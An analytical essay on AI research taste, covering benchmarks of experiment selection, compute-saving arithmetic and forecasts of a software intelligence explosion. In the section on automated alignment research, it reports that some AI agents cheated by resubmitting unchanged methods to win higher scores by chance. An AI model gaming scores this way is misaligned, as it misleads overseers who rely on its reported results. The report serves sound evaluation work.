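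OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% when it could search earlier papers, and 77% after further training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs. The same training raised GPT-3.5's score only from 45% to 53.7%, so the pairs had no obvious clue that a weaker model could learn.

The first of these scores is better than it looks, because guessing at random each time would score only 25%. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Some of the improvement from training may therefore reflect more consistent answers rather than new knowledge.

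Twenty-five researchers in natural-language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained model. Even the best researcher on each topic, picked after the answers were known, reached 60%. The model's lead over the majority vote was seven pairs, and the researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, much less than they might spend on a real decision.

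Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared sense of what works than it seems, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. If five people voted by coin flip, each would agree with the majority 69% of the time.

The trained model was also right on 21 of 33 unpublished pairs (63.6%), a score that guessing could plausibly match. Wen and colleagues checked for several shortcuts the model might have used, and found that its accuracy barely depended on which idea was newer or on whether they attached a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea. But the training labels come from published results, which include false successes, so the model may have partly learned which ideas researchers report as better.

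*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on public leaderboard results match or beat leading general-purpose models at comparing research ideas to predict which will succeed. The paper does not establish how much the small models would help someone choose ideas.

### Predicting the size of a result

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked models to predict an experiment's score instead of picking a winner. For each of 1,173 experiments from 120 research runs, they gave the models a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. They measured the error relative to how much scores in that run had typically changed from one experiment to the next.

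Using the last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. Some error is unavoidable because results vary between seeds. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it by about October 2030.

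This is stronger evidence of foresight than the choices between proposals, but the task is also easier in that the model already knows how similar experiments turned out. It can therefore predict the effect of a small change without knowing whether a new research direction would work.

### Ideas that succeed, and the number of tries

AI agents have also produced methods that beat those of experienced researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem at once for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the score. The agents tried 44 to 221 methods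 per problem. The best method for each problem closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, supplied 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for six researchers. But the 85% is an average of each run's best result, chosen from more than 150 attempts in the run shown, while the 20% is an average of single attempts.

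The agents could have won without better judgment, simply because they tried more ideas. Suppose every idea's score, whether the idea came from an agent or a researcher, was an independent draw from the same distribution. With 150 agent ideas and four human ones, the best would come from an agent about 97% of the time. The agents would then win all seven contests about 83% of the time.

That calculation leaves out what the agents learned along the way. They shared results and built on one another's methods, and their best scores kept rising. Learning from results is part of research taste, but the human researchers had no chance to do it, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They also note that the best of about 150 noisy scores overstates how good a method is. Luck doesn't explain all of the gains, though, because the top-scoring method for each of the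 ten problems also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on judgment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups of runs reached similar scores. A good starting idea may help little when the next attempt takes only half an hour on one chip.

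This search was practical because each attempt took little money and compute. Chen and colleagues report a cost of roughly $4 per agent-hour. At that rate, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, and the 150 training runs used about 75 chip-hours. A researcher paid $150 an hour would cost up to $1,200 for one idea. But if each attempt needed 100 chips for a day, 150 attempts would use 360,000 chip-hours, and a laboratory would have much more reason to choose carefully which ones to run.

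Repeated attempts also give agents more chances to exploit noise. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the agents' attempts for cheating. In some of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

### Research taste with a fixed compute budget

The main experiment in TasteVal limits the number of tries by giving people and models the same compute. It has eight AI research tasks, each with a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a data-center chip. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent implements everyone's experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

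The compute multiplier is the compute that the best human attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempt. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Leading models have improved much faster at reaching good results early than at finding better ones by the end. Their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months.

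The multiplier counts only the compute that experiments use, not the compute a model uses to reason about them. More reasoning may raise the multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. The model often predicted results in advance and wrote down when it would abandon an experiment.

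The models mostly chose well among known techniques. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component missing from the published literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' final submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not require a new component.

Every task also has a fast and reliable score, which laboratories often lack. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall could be due to chance, and the human baseline still came from experts who had seen the scores. The experts were also better at judging whether a gain was real. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between runs, and later ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new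 seed.

Choosing which problem to work on may be harder for models than designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### From accuracy to compute saved

A laboratory can use a predictor as a filter and run only the ideas that pass. The earlier formula for the share of positive results that are true also gives the hit rate among those ideas, with the filter in place of the test. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ideas are good, and the predictor passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Then 16 good ideas and 196 bad ones pass, so the hit rate rises from 2% to about 7.5%. This cuts the number of screening runs per good idea nearly fourfold, from 50 to about 13, but the laboratory loses four of the 20 good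 ideas.

The saving in total compute is smaller. If screening an idea takes 1 unit of compute and confirming it takes 50, the total per insight falls from 100 units to 63. If confirming it takes 5 units, the total falls from 55 to 18.

We can compare this filter with the tests above if we assume that the predictor scores each idea and that the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width. A predictor that passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones would then pick the better idea 88% of the time when given one of each. The trained model from Wen and colleagues picked correctly 77% of the time on the full test and 64% on the harder pairs. Suppose 2% of a laboratory's ideas are good and it sets the passing score so that 10% of bad ideas pass. At 77% accuracy, 41% of the good ideas would pass, and 7.7% of the ideas that pass would be good. At 64% accuracy, those figures would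 be 22% and 4.4%.

A tenfold saving in screening requires raising the hit rate from 2% to 20%. At a 2% base rate, even perfect selection saves only a factor of 50, so the last column of the table, which covers a hundredfold saving, starts from 0.2%.

| Accuracy on mixed pairs | Good ideas kept with a tenfold saving (2% to 20%) | Good ideas kept with a hundredfold saving (0.2% to 20%) |
|---|---|---|
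| 64% | fewer than 1 in 100,000 | almost none |
| 77% | 7% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 88% | 46% | 4% |
| 95% | 79% | 32% |
| 99% | 97% | 79% |

Losing good ideas matters less if a model can generate many more, but it then has to rate them all. At 77% accuracy and a tenfold saving, the laboratory has to rate about 750 ideas for each good one it finds. If rating an idea takes 1% as much compute as a screening run, those ratings use as much compute as 7.5 screening runs. With the five remaining screening runs, the total is equivalent to 12.5 runs instead of 50, so the saving falls from tenfold to fourfold. In the hundredfold case, even a predictor with 99% accuracy would have to rate about 635 ideas per success, which reduces the saving to about 44-fold.

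A predictor might do better on a laboratory's unfiltered ideas than on pairs from published papers, because more of the unfiltered ideas are hopeless and easy to reject. But the most demanding figures in the table depend on the predictor being right about the few ideas it rates highest. When it rates thousands, it will have overestimated the chances of many of those at the top. A laboratory can measure this overestimation by running a sample of the top-rated ideas and comparing their hit rate with the predicted one. 50 screening runs would yield about ten good ideas at a true hit rate of 20%, but only about one at 2%.

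## The argument for savings of a thousandfold or more

In tests so far, AI models have used about half as much experimental compute as the best people. Some forecasters expect far larger savings. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI at the limits of intelligence could make at least 1,000 times as much progress as the best human researchers through better experiment selection alone. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from the AI evaluation organization METR, does not treat taste as a separate skill, but it warns that progress after full automation could be faster than predicted if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

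### From human variation to headroom

Kokotajlo makes the argument in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*. "Tastularity" is his word for a runaway improvement in research taste. He starts from the differences between researchers, guessing that the very best learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile of their profession. Yet the two groups have nearly the same brain size, genes and experience, so small physical differences seem to produce large differences in taste. He also sees a long tail of exceptional people and no sign that the best are close to a limit.

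Kokotajlo then imagines a population trillions of times larger. Some of its members would have at least ten times the taste of today's best scientists, with brains that look much the same. AI developers could also try sizes, architectures and amounts of experience up to a thousand times beyond the human range. Evolution explored almost none of these options. Kokotajlo would be surprised if all this added only another factor of ten. He argues that a researcher with enough taste might not need new experiments, because the old results would be enough to design the next system.

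Kokotajlo and Lifland support this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the unseen part of something is about as large as the part already seen. For example, a pyramid that has stood for millennia will probably stand for millennia more. By analogy, the best possible human researcher may be as far above today's best researchers as today's best are above their ordinary peers. They guess that a thousand or a million Earths would produce someone about ten times better than today's best. They call this guess highly speculative and offer no calculation for minds outside the human range.

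Their forecast uses only part of the 1,000-fold headroom. In it, AI that matches the best researchers, but is faster and more numerous, speeds up algorithmic progress 25-fold. Superintelligence speeds it up 2,000-fold, so going beyond the best human level adds a further factor of 80. They expect taste to matter this much because experiments that are *N* times as valuable give *N* times the progress, even with the same chips and everything else unchanged.

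### What eight guesses can support

The main evidence for large differences in taste is a small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median researcher. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times as fast. For experiment selection alone, the median was 3.25 times.

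With eight answers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median must span the full range from lowest to highest. The answers are also guesses by people who may share the forecasters' views, about companies that have never existed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to researchers' pay. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) confirms that the top researchers at leading laboratories earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but argues that the differences in skill may be much smaller. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and got most of the fame. Small differences in skill can lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and hiring more people can't make up for lower quality. AI research meets both conditions. If a laboratory can run only ten large experiments at a time, someone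 who gets insights from three of them may be worth far more than someone who gets insights from two, even though the first is only 1.5 times as productive.

Luck can produce large differences too. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled researchers each try 50 ideas, and each idea has a 2% chance of working. The median researcher has one success, while the luckiest typically has five or six. Colleagues who have worked together for years can judge each other on more than a count of successes, but they can't completely remove luck from their impressions.

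Some of what looks like taste is also knowledge gained from experiments run on other people's compute. Epoch AI notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. In *My Research Process*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda says that talent matters but that people largely learn taste. If so, two researchers with equally long careers may differ because they saw different experiments, and the causes of that difference are larger than Kokotajlo assumes.

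The survey is still reasonable evidence that people inside AI companies see large differences between their colleagues. No one knows how much of the difference would remain if everyone had the same information and resources.

### Beyond the best researcher

Even if the 3.25-fold difference is accurate, it is weak evidence of how far the tail extends. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and the best has 3.25 times the taste of the median. The table compares that person with the best member of a larger population, under two assumptions about the tail. The first is a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. Kokotajlo and Lifland use it in their forecast. The second is a power law, in which exceptional people are more common.

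| Population | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times larger | 1.9 times better | 3.7 times better |
| 1 million times larger | 3.0 times | 14 times |
| 1 trillion times larger | 6.4 times | 190 times |

On the lognormal curve, someone ten times better would appear only in a population about 30 quadrillion times larger. A more generous reading considers all AI researchers, since Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading company has 3 to 10 times the taste of the median worldwide. If the company's best researcher is the best of 100,000 worldwide, the lognormal curve gives a factor of about 4 to 7 for a million Earths. That is closer to their guess of ten, but both readings give factors far below 1,000.

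A distribution with a ceiling just above today's best would fit the survey equally well. Suppose a useful experiment takes five correct judgments, and one mistake ruins it. If the median researcher gets each judgment right 75% of the time, 24% of their experiments are useful. If the best researcher is right 95% of the time, 77% are useful, which is 3.3 times as many. A perfect researcher would produce only 1.3 times as many useful experiments as the best. Modest differences in several skills can therefore multiply into a large difference in results, even when the best researcher is already close to the limit.

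In a later survey, 12 people also estimated the taste of researchers at the 90th percentile, and their answers roughly fit a lognormal curve up to the best researcher. This is some evidence against a ceiling within the human range. It doesn't show what happens beyond that range, and minds with a different architecture would not come from the human distribution. The argument makes it unlikely that the best living researcher is the best possible one, but the step from there to 1,000 rests on intuition about minds that nobody has observed. In the AI Futures Project's revised forecast, *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues still expect better taste to be the main driver of any software-only acceleration, but they say that only some of the model's parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

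### Whether such valuable experiments exist

A researcher with 1,000 times the taste also needs experiments that are 1,000 times as valuable as the ones other people run. Lifland's early simulation makes this requirement explicit. In *Pseudocode for the model*, a team with taste *T* draws *T* possible experiments at random and runs the one with the highest value per unit of time. The table applies this rule to experiments of equal length, under three assumptions about how their value varies. Each figure is the average value of the chosen experiment, compared with a random one.

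| Experiments to choose from (*T*) | 2% work, all equally valuable | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 times | 2.9 times | 4.2 times |
| 1,000 | 50 times | 7.5 times | 89 times |
| 1 million | 50 times | 14 times | 8,900 times |

In the first case, the saving is still limited to 1/α. With an exponential tail, each fixed increase in value makes ideas rarer by the same factor, so even a perfect choice among a million ideas gains only a factor of 14. With the power law used here, ideas twice as valuable are always about 2.8 times as rare, and a thousandfold gain requires choosing the best of about 37,000 ideas. A thousandfold saving is therefore possible if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, as one of Forethought's interviewees suspected, and if a selector can recognize them without running them.

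Confirming that ideas work also limits the savings. When confirmation takes a lot of compute, even perfect selection can save less than a factor of two. To save a thousandfold, a laboratory needs predictions reliable enough that it can skip most confirmation runs or test many ideas in one. Epoch AI describes something like this, called "yolo runs", in which a researcher with deep intuition makes many ambitious changes in one training run instead of testing each separately. If 50 changes work together, they share the compute needed to confirm them, but if the run fails, the researcher has to find out which change was responsible.

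### The ideal reasoner

Another argument for large headroom comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares human researchers with an ideal reasoner rather than with each other. An ideal reasoner draws every justified conclusion from the evidence. *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) considers how much evidence it takes to pick the right theory from 100 million candidates, which is about 27 bits by the same arithmetic as in the halving search. A test that provided only 20 bits would leave about a hundred candidates. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out general relativity, his theory of gravity, when he first wrote it down, years before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919.

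Yudkowsky goes further in *That Alien Message* (2008), which imagines a civilization of very intelligent people who receive about 4 million bits from another universe, at one bit per second. They eventually work out much of that universe's physics from this and a few later messages. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He argues that people are far from the theoretical limit, which is a reasoner with infinite computing power that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity.

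The bit counts leave a lot of room for savings in AI research. If a laboratory records only whether an idea worked, a run with a 2% chance of success supplies about 0.14 bits on average, and collecting 27 bits takes at least 190 runs. A reasoner that learned 1,000 times as much would need about 140 bits from each run. The full record of a training run, including the loss at every step and measurements from inside the model, contains far more than that.

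But much of that record may be redundant or irrelevant. The physicist who writes as titotal raises this objection to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). After 20 frames of a falling apple, the 21st adds almost no information. No number of frames would reveal the gravitational pull between two apples, because a light breeze moves them far more. To measure such a pull, Henry Cavendish needed a heavy ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but argues that it would still need those experiments.

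Einstein's success is also weaker evidence than it looks. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that most theorists wrongly believe they have the right theory, so Einstein may just have been lucky. A laboratory that remembers its researchers' correct hunches and forgets the others would overestimate taste in the same way.

The objection about missing experiments is weaker in AI research than in physics. A laboratory's records come from deliberate experiments, many of which change one thing at a time. More importantly, a training run is a calculation whose code and data the laboratory already has. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict the result without any earlier experiments by working through the calculation, but this would save nothing because it would take as much compute as the run itself.

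The ideal reasoner therefore shows that the information is available, but not that anyone can extract it with less compute. Commenters on titotal's essay raised the same problem, and one pointed out that an ordinary computer can't faithfully simulate most quantum systems in a reasonable time. Computer scientists have proved that some calculations have no shortcut that is much faster. Nobody has proved this of training runs, and the rules that predict good learning rates from model size are such shortcuts. A laboratory also needs only the approximate size of a gain, which may be much easier to predict than everything the run would produce. But each prediction must take very little compute, because rating many ideas can use up much of the saving, as in the earlier filter example.

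### Taste as a stock that loses value

Oliver Sourbut, another AI researcher, describes taste as a stock of knowledge that researchers build up by seeing experiments, directly or through papers and conversations. He disputes the idea that it is a general ability that intelligence can simply raise. That knowledge loses value as people forget it and as research moves into areas where it no longer applies. In *You can't skip exploration*, he argues that even the fastest and best-informed reasoner would have to run experiments to discover what it doesn't know. Better reasoning would help it choose those experiments, but he expects the benefit of more thinking to shrink quickly until new results arrive.

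A simple version of this model shows why a thousandfold gain would be hard to sustain. Suppose progress equals taste multiplied by the number of experiments, and each unit of progress makes a fixed share of the stock obsolete. A laboratory with twice the taste then moves the frontier twice as fast, so it loses twice the share of a stock that is twice as large, and must learn four times as much from each experiment to replace the loss. The required learning grows with the square of taste, so 1,000 times the taste requires learning a million times as much from each experiment.

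That result depends heavily on how fast taste goes out of date. Some lessons, such as measuring the noise between identical runs before trusting a gain, stay useful for years. If AI could find general principles that explain why training methods work, its stock of taste would go out of date slowly and could grow much larger. Sourbut treats how fast taste goes out of date as an open question, and allows that AI might learn more from each experiment than people do, which would raise the level that taste can reach.

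In a reply to Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a way AI could develop taste faster than people do. A developer could train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, small and large. Each prediction has a clear right answer, so the model gets reliable feedback. A person who saw one result every working day would need about 40 years to see 10,000. The developer could then use the model to skip experiments with predictable results and run those likely to teach it the most. Greenblatt expects this training to be somewhat tricky but not especially hard, though he has no firm view on how much it would increase the returns to algorithmic progress.

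The method already works on a small scale, since training on past results greatly improved the predictions of one model described earlier. But a laboratory can gain new knowledge from its existing records only once. After that, new results arrive only as fast as its chips can produce them, and Sourbut's objection applies again unless what the model has learned carries over to new kinds of research.

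### Observations that would separate the two views

A laboratory could measure how quickly taste loses value by training a model on its experiments up to some date, then testing the model's predictions, without further training, on the experiments of each later month. If accuracy fell sharply within a few months, Sourbut's account would fit better, and a large advantage would need a constant supply of new experiments. If the model still predicted results accurately after the laboratory had changed its architecture or training methods, taste would look more like the general ability that Kokotajlo describes.

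The laboratory could also give the same records to a weaker and a stronger model, and then give both models ten times as many records. If the stronger model did much better than the weaker one with the same records, that would mean better reasoning can extract much more from the same evidence, as Yudkowsky argues. If only the additional records helped, experiments would still be the limiting factor.

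To test the premise about people, researchers could work on a series of unfamiliar problems with the same compute and background information. If the same few people won by large margins each time, the differences in taste would be real and general. If the winners kept changing, much of what colleagues call taste would be luck or private knowledge.

The trend in TasteVal will also provide limited evidence about the thousandfold claim. If the compute multiplier of leading models kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach 1,000 in a little over two years. If it leveled off at a few times the best human level while models kept improving at other work, that would count against the claim. But TasteVal's budgets are small, so a model with a multiplier of 1,000 would have to match the best human result in under two and a half minutes, which is too short for most training runs. Testing the claim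 directly would require much larger tasks, on which the best people need thousands of chip-hours.

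## When better selection would compound

If research taste became a thousand times better and then stopped improving, AI progress would speed up only for a while, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and eventually cancel the advantage. Compute savings can compound only if taste keeps improving faster than ideas get harder to find.

### The growth equation

A model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes this condition exact. Adapted to experiment selection, it is:

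dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

S is software efficiency, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. X is experiment throughput. T is research taste, measured as the progress an experiment yields compared with what a researcher of today's skill would get at the same stage. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by S gives the growth rate as a proportion of current efficiency:

growth rate = T × X / S^β

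If taste and throughput stay fixed, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β. In the earlier example, each doubling needed 1.5 times as many experiments as the one before, so β was 0.585 (2^0.585 = 1.5).

This case assumes that better software also improves taste, so that T rises in proportion to S^m. If m is 1, taste doubles whenever efficiency doubles. With fixed throughput, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if m is smaller. The table uses a β of 0.585 and a first doubling of 12 months.

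| m | Gain in taste per doubling of efficiency | Second doubling | Sixth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9 months | 2.8 months |
| 0.585 | 50% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.322 | 25% | 14.4 months | 30 months |

When m is 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that the equation predicts infinitely many of them within 48 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats such a result as a sign that some factor missing from the model must become dominant before then. It also shows that progress can accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. For example, if each doubling raises the growth rate by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the doublings take roughly 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and their total length grows without limit. Here m always exceeds β, but by a shrinking amount.

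### What a one-off saving buys

Suppose instead that taste improves once, by a factor of *k*, and then stays there. Progress is *k* times as fast at first, but it slows to its old rate by the time S^β has risen by a factor of *k*, which happens when efficiency has risen by a factor of *k*^(1/β). In the earlier example, progress after a tenfold saving returns to its old rate once efficiency has risen 51-fold, or just under six doublings.

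Economists call the exponent the returns to research, *r*, which equals 1/β in this simple form of the equation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for three fields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, a tenfold saving lasts until efficiency has risen 16-fold to 80-fold.

Solving the equation also shows that if efficiency initially grows at rate *g*, progress stays above its old rate for (*r*/*g*) × (1 − 1/*k*). The table assumes a starting rate at which efficiency would triple in a year, an estimate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

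| One-off saving | Gain in efficiency before progress is back to its old rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.3-fold to 3.7-fold | 7 to 10 months |
| 10-fold | 16-fold to 80-fold | 12 to 19 months |
| 1,000-fold | 4,000-fold to 500,000-fold | 13 to 21 months |

A larger saving buys far more progress but hardly any more time, because a faster laboratory also uses up the easier ideas faster.

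Without the tenfold saving, efficiency would have risen about twofold to threefold over the same 12 to 19 months, and its growth rate would have fallen by almost half. The laboratory that made the saving keeps its lead permanently, and its efficiency ends up 16 to 80 times as high as it would otherwise have been. But in the long run, efficiency grows no faster.

### How quickly ideas get harder

The estimates of *r* are based on limited data. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field, and output by the average rate at which the field's algorithms became more efficient. They looked for values of *r* that would connect the two. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had developed the method in *Estimating Idea Production* and also applied it to other kinds of software. The table gives 90% intervals.

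| Field | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 | |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | |

Computer chess has the best data of any field, because engine ratings record progress over time instead of giving one average. The estimate for chess is 0.825, which means a tenfold saving would be used up before the gain reached sevenfold.

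Other methods also give lower values for AI. When Ho and Whitfill replaced papers with OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers, their figures implied an *r* of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic about the returns. It estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has grown.

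Estimates of *r* could be too low or too high. Ho and Whitfill note that language-model research borrows from other fields (the Transformer drew on computer vision, for example), and that leaving out slower-growing academic research may make *r* look too low. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the measured software progress may have depended on that growth, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

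Forecasters usually apply *r* to the number of researchers, not to their taste. If AI does all the research and the effective workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and calculated that each doubling of software efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before.

*r* alone doesn't determine whether better taste compounds. The full version of Jones's equation raises research effort to a power, λ. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 1.4 times as much progress, partly because they duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r*, which is the ratio λ/β. But better taste makes each experiment more valuable without adding people who get in each other's way, so whether it compounds depends on β itself. The same *r* can therefore imply a low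 or a high threshold for taste. The table shows how much taste has to improve with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress from slowing.

| Progress from doubling the research effort | If *r* is 1.2 | If *r* is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as much (λ = 0.5) | 33% | 20% |
| 2 times as much (λ = 1) | 78% | 44% |
| 2.6 times as much (λ = 1.4) | 124% | 67% |

The last row uses the average λ that Chan and colleagues report. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double progress. They explain that the data are too sparse to estimate the two exponents separately, though the ratio may still be about right. λ matters just as much for a one-off saving. The range of 16-fold to 80-fold for a tenfold improvement in taste assumes a λ of 1. If λ is 0.5, the same improvement lasts for a gain of between 250-fold and 6,300-fold.

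### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, uses this condition most fully. In its simulations, software efficiency grows according to the same equation, and taste is the main driver once AI does all the coding.

The model measures taste on a human scale, where the median researcher at a leading company scores 1 and a top researcher, about one in a thousand, scores 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal curve between them, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by about 1.5. The model assumes that AI climbs this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations whenever its effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises tenfold. Each tenfold rise therefore multiplies taste by the same factor, which makes taste proportional to effective compute raised to the power m. The forecasters estimated how fast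 AI climbs from how quickly it had passed through the human range on other measures.

Lifland's median parameters imply an m of about 0.25 and a β of about 0.32, so better taste alone is not quite enough for compounding. Each doubling of software efficiency would take about 5% longer than the last. The forecast's figure is 20% because it is per doubling of research speed, which requires about four doublings of efficiency.

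Lifland is very uncertain about these values, so the model draws them at random for each simulation. In 38% of simulations, m exceeds β, which produces a taste-only singularity. In 17% of simulations, each doubling of research speed takes at most 70% as long as the one before.

Two 2026 updates revised the inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only minor changes to Kokotajlo's assumptions about takeoff speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Lifland's estimates of taste based on a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, apparently an early version of TasteVal. Lifland raised the gap between the median and the top researcher from 3.7 to 4, and the rate at which AI moves up the scale from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo's values were already higher, and their colleague Brendan Halstead added his own estimates.

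The table works out what these revisions imply for m, assuming that β has stayed at Lifland's December value for all three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Rate of climb | Top researcher's taste | m | Length of each doubling of research speed, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 21% longer |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
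| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

Three forecasters who work together and use the same model thus fall on both sides of the threshold. Their estimates differ by less than the uncertainty in any of their inputs.

The model also extends the lognormal curve far beyond the human range, where there is no evidence for it. On that curve, an AI three times as far above the median as the top researcher would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51.

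### Ceilings on taste

The 38% figure leaves out the model's upper limit on how good taste can get. Lifland and his colleagues expect the limit to matter little on the way to superintelligence.

A ceiling on taste eventually makes a compounding saving bounded again. Once taste stops rising, ideas keep getting harder and progress slows. Its rate is back where it started when S^β equals the ceiling, as it would be if taste had jumped to the ceiling on the first day. How quickly taste improved affects how long this takes, but not how far efficiency has risen by then. The table uses the accelerating case again, with m = 1 and β = 0.585.

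| Ceiling on taste, compared with today | Fastest progress, compared with today | Gain in efficiency before progress is back to today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 11-fold |
| 10 times | 2.6 times | 51-fold |
| 1,000 times | 18 times | about 130,000-fold |

If taste can improve at most tenfold from today's level, progress never reaches three times its starting speed, because ideas get harder while taste is still improving. Whether selection compounds then makes little practical difference, so the disputed thousandfold headroom matters as much as the condition on m and β.

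Software efficiency may also have a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes efficiency could still rise between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold after AI takes over AI research. Even if taste can improve by as much as a thousandfold, progress in the example returns to its starting rate before efficiency has risen a millionfold.

The maximum saving from better selection rises as the base rate of good ideas falls. If the only change is that good ideas become rarer, the larger saving exactly offsets the added difficulty of finding them. If the base rate is 2% today and confirming ideas takes no compute, better selection can then speed up progress at most 50-fold, and progress can continue at that rate without slowing. But if the remaining good ideas are also less valuable, or take more compute to confirm, progress slows even with perfect selection.

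Cunningham and colleagues describe another way acceleration could end, which they call a growth spurt. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the software than others, especially those where it can easily check the result. If the code that runs on the chips already runs at half the possible speed, AI can at most double that speed. Overall progress accelerates while such gains last, and then depends on the parts AI is worse at improving.

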